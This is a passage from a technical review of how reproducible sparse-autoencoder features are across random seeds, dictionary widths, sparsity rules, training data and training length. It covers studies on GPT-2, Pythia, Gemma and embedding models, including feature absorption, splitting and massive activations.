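| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest features are the least consistent, which agrees with the GPT-2 result that unstable features are less active. However, frequency only roughly predicts whether a given feature is consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that their most active latents had matches in all eight other SAEs and their least active ones had none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than typical matched ones.

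The highest sharing rate comes from an SAE with only 15 latents. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained it to sort the steps that models take when they reason at length before answering. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the reasoning and let at most three latents be active per sentence. Across five seeds for a model with 7 billion parameters, an average of 93.3% of features matched, or 14 out of 15, and the rate for individual pairs of runs ranged from 80% to 100%.

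Such a coarse classification reassuringly doesn't depend much on the seed, but this is little evidence about a dictionary with thousands of specific features. The figure itself may also be flawed. Venhoff and colleagues remark that cosines between latents of the same dictionary were consistently near 1, which would mean that almost any latent would match almost any other. That is hard to reconcile with the pairs that failed to match, so the remark may describe something else. Comparing deliberately mismatched latents would settle whether the matches are meaningful.

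At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds. Two latents counted as a match only if they were each other's nearest neighbours and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The study used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, both intact and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The TopK SAEs had eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, which is not unusual, but they were trained on just 1.5 million tokens.

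### Why the figures disagree

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 7B reasoning model, sentence averages | 15 | One-to-one match, cosine above 0.7 | 93% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean cosine of one-to-one pairs | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 65,536 | Mean cosine of one-to-one pairs | 0.79 |
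| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction, cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Strict encoder and decoder rule | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Strict encoder and decoder rule | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | Strict encoder and decoder rule | 30% |
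| Borobia and colleagues | Three models of 1–2B, residual stream | 8 per coordinate | Mutual nearest neighbours, cosine at least 0.7 | 1–4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from reporting results in different measures. A PW-MCC of 0.82 is the mean cosine similarity across matched pairs, not the share of features that match. In Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M comparison, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could pass a threshold of 0.7. That is compatible with the 75% for GPT-2 at the same width.

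The strict rule lowers the rate because the encoder rows must match as well. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, and 56.9% of the features were stable. Each stable feature has a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, so the average sharing rate must be at least 54%. Paulo and Belrose found a rate of 42% with a dictionary of the same width on nearly the same model, so width can't explain the gap. Their stricter rule could, as could their use of MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

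Both EleutherAI and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less across seeds when other choices stay fixed. The low figure for Llama 3 8B may be due more to the SAE's 131,000 latents than to the size of the model. Paulo and Belrose report more overlap in smaller models, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at 16,384 latents, 8.0% of features were unstable at layer 7 of GPT-2 and 1.3% at layer 12 of the much larger Gemma-2-2B. The layer can matter as much as the model. Within GPT-2, the unstable fraction fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10.

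Borobia and colleagues' very low rates probably reflect short training, since an SAE's features may still be changing after 1.5 million tokens. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, the share of features passing the strict rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

### Starting weights and data order

Paulo and Belrose, EleutherAI, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept the data order fixed, so their figures measure the effect of the starting weights alone. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an older study of GPT-2, let the seed determine both the weights and the data samples, and still reported that its results were robust to changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose cite it among the studies that found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, and attribute the high figure to smaller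 dictionaries and the use of ReLU. Evidently, seeds can still agree when the data changes along with the weights.

Data order seems to matter even less when the starting weights are the same. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained the SAEs for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a model that takes both images and text, with a new seed and a new data order. For more than 99.5% of latents, the best match in the second run had the same index, and the average cosine similarity between latents with the same index was 0.93. Independent runs could not have matching indices this often by chance, so both must have started from the same weights, probably those of an existing dictionary.

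Shared starting weights can affect feature matching more than a change in the model does. Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs for the intact Gemma 3 1B with SAEs for a version with 30% of its weights pruned, and up to 67% of features matched. Only 2.7% matched between SAEs trained on the intact model with different seeds. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as proof that their comparison measures real effects of pruning. However, they trained the pruned model's SAEs with the same seed as the reference SAEs, and pruning a model should not make its features easier to find again. More likely, the two SAEs began with the same directions and short training did not move them far. *Aligned Training* describes a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, which were designed to be more stable but owed their apparent advantage to shared initialisation.

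The right baseline for comparing checkpoints therefore depends on how the dictionaries were initialized. If they were initialized independently, the fraction of features shared between independent seeds on one checkpoint is a fair baseline. If they started from the same weights, that baseline is far too low, and the comparison needs a second dictionary trained on the original checkpoint from those same initial weights, with the data in a different order.

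## Which choices in the training recipe change the features?

Changing only the random seed replaces many of a dictionary's features, so the effect of any other change to the recipe should be compared with that baseline. Some choices affect how well repeated runs of the same recipe agree, while others affect which features the dictionary contains. A recipe can produce nearly the same features on every run even if other recipes don't produce them.

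### The sparsity rule

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents: ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations well at several values of $k$. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

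| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
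| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs are by far the most repeatable. With 62 active latents per token, a ReLU SAE has only about 50 unstable features out of 16,384, compared with about 1,600 for a TopK SAE with 64. However, the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, while the TopK SAE leaves 10.8%.

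Worse reconstruction accounts for only part of the difference. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents per token explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and has about a ninth as many unstable features. However, it uses nearly three times as many latents. JumpReLU has a better tradeoff. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

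One likely explanation is that TopK's main loss measures only reconstruction error. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well with $k$ latents, this loss is the same for both, whereas an L1 penalty is lower for the one with smaller latent values. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that extra penalties leave fewer near-equivalent solutions, and that an L1-style term may partly explain JumpReLU's stability. TopK and BatchTopK give almost identical results, so it seems to make little difference whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch.

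### The number of active latents

Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubled the fraction of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs. A small $k$ therefore seems better for stability, but it can distort what the latents respond to.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly, then found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe.

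In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. When the latent for S was active, the word usually started with S, but the latent missed many such words. In dictionaries with a high L0, the latents were active on more of the right words, but also on more of the wrong ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25. No SAE did as well as the probes. The results also varied between letters, so Chanin and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as an optimal L0.

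### How a feature splits

A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives an example of this feature splitting in GPT-2. An SAE with 768 latents has one latent for weekdays in general, while an SAE with 49,152 has separate latents for individual days. The general weekday direction is close to the mean of the directions for individual days.

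Splitting can look like either survival or loss in a comparison of directions. Suppose that the general direction is exactly the mean of seven day directions, and that each pair of days has a cosine of $c$. The cosine between the general direction and any one day is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+6c}{7}}.$$

If $c$ is 0.5, this is 0.76, and the weekday feature has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. If $c$ is 0.3, it is 0.63, and the feature seems to have vanished, although the wider dictionary still covers every weekday.

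Chanin and colleagues also found splitting among their letter features. In one dictionary for layer 0, latent 7112 responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to words that start with a capital "L". To detect such cases, they trained classifiers that could use only a few latents and counted a split when adding one more latent raised the F1 score by over 0.03. A second latent clearly improved the classifier for L but made almost no difference for N. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries, so width is not the only cause.

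### How one latent absorbs another

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which need not be a problem because the more specific latents are still easy to find. Chanin and colleagues traced the earlier example of "short" in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3. The general latent for S, number 6510, has an F1 score of 0.81, but latent 1085 takes its place on "short". Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

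Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this hidden component. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent had little effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". If the activation on "short" is $a+b$, two separate latents would each need a value of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. One latent with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the L1 penalty to about 1.41 and leaves only one latent active.

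Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, feature 1's latent absorbed feature 0's direction, and feature 0's latent was inactive when feature 1 was present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the samples and feature 1 in 5%, so feature 0's latent was inactive on a fifth of the samples where it should have been active, though its decoder direction was still correct.

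Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Is any width the right one?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that simply training a wider SAE is unlikely to produce a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs (stitching), and atomicity by training a second SAE on the directions of the first.

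Stitching starts by adding one latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one:

$$\hat h_{\text{new}} = \hat h_{\text{narrow}} + z_j d_j.$$

Adding latent $j$ to the narrow dictionary should lower the reconstruction error if the latent carries information that the dictionary lacks, and raise it if the dictionary already covers that information, because the new SAE's reconstruction then includes it twice.

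Bussmann and Leask compared two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wider dictionary, 657 latents had no counterpart in the narrower one with a cosine above 0.7. Adding these to the narrower one individually reduced its reconstruction error in 628 cases, and adding all 657 together cut it by almost 10%. Of the other 879 latents, 598 increased the error when added individually. One of the 657 responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrower dictionary, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine of only 0.35 with it.

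The narrow dictionary was therefore incomplete. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern at larger widths. They turned each SAE step by step into the next size up, from 768 latents to 12,288, by adding the new latents and swapping groups of similar ones. Reconstruction improved on average both when they added latents and when they swapped them. Their cut-off between new and similar latents was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2. They chose these values after exploring the data, so the number of "new" latents depends partly on that choice.

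Some latents in the wide dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrow ones, which suggests that features can merge as well as split. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination and activate only that one. This makes the wider dictionary sparser, even though "blue square" is not an atomic feature.

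Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. The review manuscript of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE used an average of four latents to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

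The components closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries combine features from narrow ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-2 could also have a separate representation of Einstein despite the shared components, because a model could store a distinct feature in a direction that overlaps with those of related features.

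### Features that survive at every larger width

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list of $M$ atoms. They prove that, with a suitable $k$ and sufficiently varied data, a dictionary too narrow to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones. If $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ are the fractions of inputs on which the atoms occur, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

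$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so wider dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, though. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$.

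Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings. For Google's Gemini embedding model, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in all five wider SAEs. For Nvidia's Nemotron model, 69.4% did. Matching features by activity instead of direction gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

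For the Gemini model, they also retrained three of the dictionaries with a new seed and with $k$ raised to 128:

| Width | Matched with a new seed | Matched when $k$ rises to 128 | Matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ($k$ = 32) | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% (of 8) |
| 4,096 ($k$ = 32) | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% (of 5) |
| 32,768 ($k$ = 64) | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% (of 2) |

At the two larger widths, requiring a match in every wider dictionary lowers agreement by only 14 and 6 percentage points more than changing the seed does. Much of the apparent sensitivity to width may therefore be sensitivity to the seed. The sharp fall in seed agreement at 32,768 latents is still hard to explain with a theory of fixed atoms, even one that allows rare features to differ.

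In the same dictionaries, a feature splits and then comes back. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words with that beginning that activate the general latent for "a".

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have taken over most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary has both the specific latents and a general one. When Peng and colleagues raised $k$ in the narrower dictionaries to the value used in the widest ones, the temporary loss of the general latent no longer occurred. This suggests that the limit on active latents, more than the width, causes this kind of splitting.

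### Reconciling the two accounts of width

The two sets of results are largely compatible, because a wide dictionary can keep most of a narrow one's features and also contain thousands of new ones. Leask and colleagues looked for new latents in the wide dictionary, while Peng and colleagues checked which of the narrow dictionary's features survived in the wide one. It is still disputed whether wider dictionaries approach a fixed set of atoms or keep producing new combinations.

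Differences in L0 may explain part of this dispute. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask list, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128 over their range of widths, so general and specific latents could more easily be active together. A GPT-2 experiment that raised L0 along with width would test this explanation.

The models also differ, because an embedding covers a whole text while a residual stream vector covers only one token. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test, so their 70% figure is not yet an estimate for the features that most interpretability research uses.

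In ordinary language models, widening the dictionary can make features more repeatable at one layer and less repeatable at another. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened TopK dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable fraction fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the stable fraction fell from 68.1% to 50.9%.

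### The training data

Changing the data can affect features more than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their texts. One contained all the texts, one contained only the datasets built from Wikipedia, one contained the remaining datasets, and the other two came from dividing the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of mixtures. Matching by activity gave a similar range, 22% to 61%.

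Some of these pairs shared much of their data, so the range is not limited to unrelated datasets. There is no seed comparison at this width, but seed agreement was 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so it is probably between those figures here. The best cross-dataset matches may be close to seed agreement, but the worst are far below it.

General similarity between the datasets does not fully explain the remaining overlap. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched across mixtures, and the median was 1%. SAE features that were common in both datasets were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. A feature that occurs mainly in one kind of text, such as medical notes or code, is therefore less likely to appear in a dictionary trained on other kinds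 of text.

### The length of training

Training for longer makes features more stable, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion for their main GPT-2 recipe. The unstable fraction fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable fraction kept rising more and more slowly.

The unstable fraction was already below 10% at 1 billion tokens, so training ten times as long lowered it by at most two percentage points. Undertraining therefore can't be the main reason the remaining unstable features depend on the seed, though it can be in a run of only a few million tokens, as in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison.

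### Ranking the choices

A forum study of GPT-2 small varied most of these choices separately and counted matches by decoder direction each time. Two dictionaries with 12,288 latents that differed only in seed shared about 55% of their features. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared only 6–29%, and the overlap was lowest between children's stories and a broad collection of mostly web text. Raising $k$ from 16 to 64 left 33–43% of features matched, and switching between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU left 43–60% matched. When dictionary size changed, 78–89% of the features in a dictionary with 3,072 latents had a match in the one with 12,288.

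Together with the larger studies, this suggests the following order for how much each choice changes which features appear:

1. Training length has the largest effect when training is very short, and little effect beyond about a billion tokens.
2. The source of the training data comes next, especially when the texts are of very different kinds.
3. A large change in $k$ replaces more features than a new seed and can also change which inputs activate the features that remain.
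4. The sparsity rule changes the features about as much as a new seed does, or somewhat more. It has a much larger effect on repeatability, with unstable fractions from 0.3% to 9.8% at a similar L0.
5. Greater width removes the fewest existing features, although it adds many new ones.

The positions of $k$ and the sparsity rule are the least certain, since a small change in $k$ has about the same effect as changing the rule. The order could also differ for other models, because the forum study covered only GPT-2 small and the controlled comparisons of width and $k$ used embedding models. The list omits activation preprocessing because none of these comparisons varied it alone while measuring which features matched.

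## Why do dictionaries disagree, and can they be made to agree?

Longer training doesn't make all features stable, so the remaining disagreement between seeds must have other causes. Some dictionaries cover the same region of activation space with different directions. Others split one very large component of the activations in arbitrary ways. More generally, an activation can have several equally good sparse descriptions. Even when one is best, an SAE's encoder may not find it. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these problems.

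### Different directions in the same region

Two dictionaries can span the same plane without sharing a single direction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this happens to the unstable features of GPT-2. For each seed $s$, they collected the decoder directions of the unstable features in a matrix $X^{(s)}$. They then found the $r$ perpendicular directions that best capture one seed's matrix, and measured how much of another seed's matrix these directions capture:

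$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $P_r^{(a)}$ projects onto the $r$ directions from seed $a$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The directions from one seed captured the unstable features of other seeds almost as well as those of the same seed. The unstable features therefore reappear as a group, though not individually.

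The shared region is large. Effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. Some overlap is unavoidable, because even a random subspace with $r$ dimensions captures $r/768$ of any set of vectors on average. A linear classifier provides stronger evidence that unstable features tend to lie in a distinctive region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it to recognise one seed's unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost equally well on other seeds, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2.

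To test whether a shared region is enough to cause instability, they generated artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty unrestricted directions almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces the SAEs learned for them agreed across seeds better than chance.

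A free choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain such a low figure. If each SAE had spread twenty latents at random around the plane, almost every one would have had a match at a cosine of 0.7. The learned latents probably also had components outside the plane.

The reconstruction errors contained information about the missing directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples with a single active unstable latent, added that latent's contribution back to the error, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were. However, the procedure required knowing the number of true directions, and using the centres in the SAE did not improve its reconstructions. They also caution that the artificial data show one possible cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

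### Pooling features from several runs

To address this, they build a new dictionary from the features that recur. They pool the decoder directions of several SAEs, dropping any that has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining feature reappears. They then use the 16,384 most frequent features as the starting directions of a new SAE and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

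The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. On a standard set of SAE benchmarks, the pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and had better automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier can detect.

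Pools of four or ten dictionaries already consisted mostly of frequently recurring features, so pooling doesn't need all 96. It still multiplies the training compute by the number of source SAEs. Some features became less reproducible during the brief final training, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction. This training was 500 times shorter than the original runs, so it is unclear how much of the stability would survive a full run.

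Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that errors in directions with little variance count for more. This reduced instability in a single run but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### A dominant direction that TopK does not pin down

Many transformers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that massive activations make an SAE's most important features unusually dependent on the seed. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, the first principal component of the activations accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

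Call the dominant direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. An SAE can reconstruct the activation $10v$ with one latent or with two:

$$10v = 10 \cdot v = 7.07 \cdot \frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + 7.07 \cdot \frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The $u$ components cancel, so both reconstructions are exact. If $k$ is at least 2, both stay within the limit on active latents, so the TopK loss is zero in either case. An L1 penalty would be lower in the first case, because the latent values add up to 10, compared with 14.14 in the second.

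The angle $\theta$ between each of the two latents and $v$ can also be any other value below 90 degrees. Each latent must then have a value of $10/(2\cos\theta)$, and the total is $10/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta$ is zero. Delisle and Tan prove that the values in an exact reconstruction add up to at least the length of the activation, with equality only if every active latent points in the same direction as the activation.

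Since $u$ can be any of the many directions perpendicular to $v$, different seeds are unlikely to produce the same one. If another seed produces $u'$, perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, then $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v+u')/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0.5, which is below the usual threshold for a match. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for latents that jointly reconstruct $v$. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another seed.

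A theoretical result for L1 penalties supports this explanation. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that if activations vary along only one direction, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions. One latent is enough if the penalty is small and the activation is at its minimum more than half the time.

### Why the most important features are the least stable

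Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The example above shows why tiles rank so highly. Removing the first of the two latents leaves $5v - 5u$, which has only half of the dominant component and adds a large $u$ component that was not in the activation. To measure the effect of such added components, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside $v$. In four of the models, this caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole contribution. The ranking therefore mostly measures the effect of disrupting the cancellation between latents, which is weak evidence of what each latent represents.

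This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the signal. However, they removed large random groups of features, while Delisle and Tan removed features one at a time. Tiles are a small part of the dictionary but make up most of the top-ranked features when each is ranked individually. Across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.11–0.19.

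Removing many tiles together also does less harm than their individual scores suggest, because their stray components disappear together. In GPT-2, removing 455 features related to the dominant direction at once raised the loss by 2.4, whereas the increases from removing just the top 50 one at a time add up to 4.8.

Even so, 2.4 is a large increase, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues saw only a modest one when they removed many unstable features. Their SAEs may have had fewer tiles or less harmful ones. Delisle and Tan cut their training texts to at most 128 tokens, which gives more weight to the first token, where massive activations are common.

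### Removing the dominant direction

The remedy is to keep the dominant direction out of the SAE. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along $v$, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. The table shows sharing rates between seeds for five of the models.

| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, direction removed | Whole dictionary, standard | Whole dictionary, direction removed |
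|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

Removing the dominant direction raised the sharing rate of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where the most important features had been less reproducible than average. The rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the general disagreement remained. The size of the effect depends on how strongly one direction dominates, which varies between models and layers.

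Reconstruction error on the remaining variance also fell, by 0.8–33.9%. On massive-activation tokens in three of the models, a standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with $v$. This problem doesn't show up in ordinary scores. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside $v$ unexplained.

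Researchers who already have a trained SAE can leave latents partly aligned with $v$ out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of active latents, and the 50 most important of the rest had sharing rates of 77.5–96%. The same problem affects crosscoders, which researchers often use to compare checkpoints. For crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the top-50 sharing rate from 3–4% to 83–93%.

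These results partly depend on measuring importance by setting latents to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's active values with other positive values from that latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the problem remained under this measure, and the correction raised the sharing rate from 27.5% to 95.5%.

### Adding an L1 penalty to TopK

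If the explanation is right, a small L1 penalty should also help. Delisle and Tan added one with weight $\beta$ to the TopK loss and compared two seeds for Pythia-1.4B. The last column gives the share of variance outside $v$ that the SAE did not explain.

| $\beta$ | Top 50 shared | Whole dictionary shared | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance outside $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
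| 0.1 | 94% | 67.5% | 63 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

A weak penalty makes the top-ranked latents agree across dictionaries without worsening reconstruction. At $\beta = 1$, agreement across the whole dictionary also rises by 17 points, with very little extra error. Stronger penalties raise agreement further, but they leave fewer latents active and make reconstruction worse. The sharing rates count only latents that are still in use, so some of the rise could come from unstable latents dying.

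In GPT-2, the penalty made runs with different seeds learn similar directions, but most of those directions still had a component along $v$. The number of latents partly aligned with $v$ rose from 65 to about 1,300, and their sharing rate rose from 3% to 72%. Going by the two-latent example, the penalty should have replaced the tiles with one latent along $v$.

### Crowded features are more stable

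*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that features with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear with other seeds than isolated ones. The study trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The result was the opposite of the study's initial expectation, which was that crowded features would be less stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate the directions.

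Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. This is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Activation frequency scored only 0.610. A classifier that combined both with four other statistics from the same training run reached 0.869.

Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder directions, so the link between them could be a geometric artefact. To check this, the researchers randomly rotated the second dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence with the first. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance.

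The matches also don't appear to be unrelated neighbours that passed the threshold because they were in a crowded region. Stable features and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90 over the same tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest for features in the most crowded regions.

The researchers take this as evidence that shared subspaces don't explain the effect, since a match in such a subspace need not be the same feature. But the test covers only stable features. Unstable features have no match to compare, so they could still come from different choices of direction within a shared region. The two findings can also both be true, because crowding is a local property and the subspace result concerns the whole set of unstable features.

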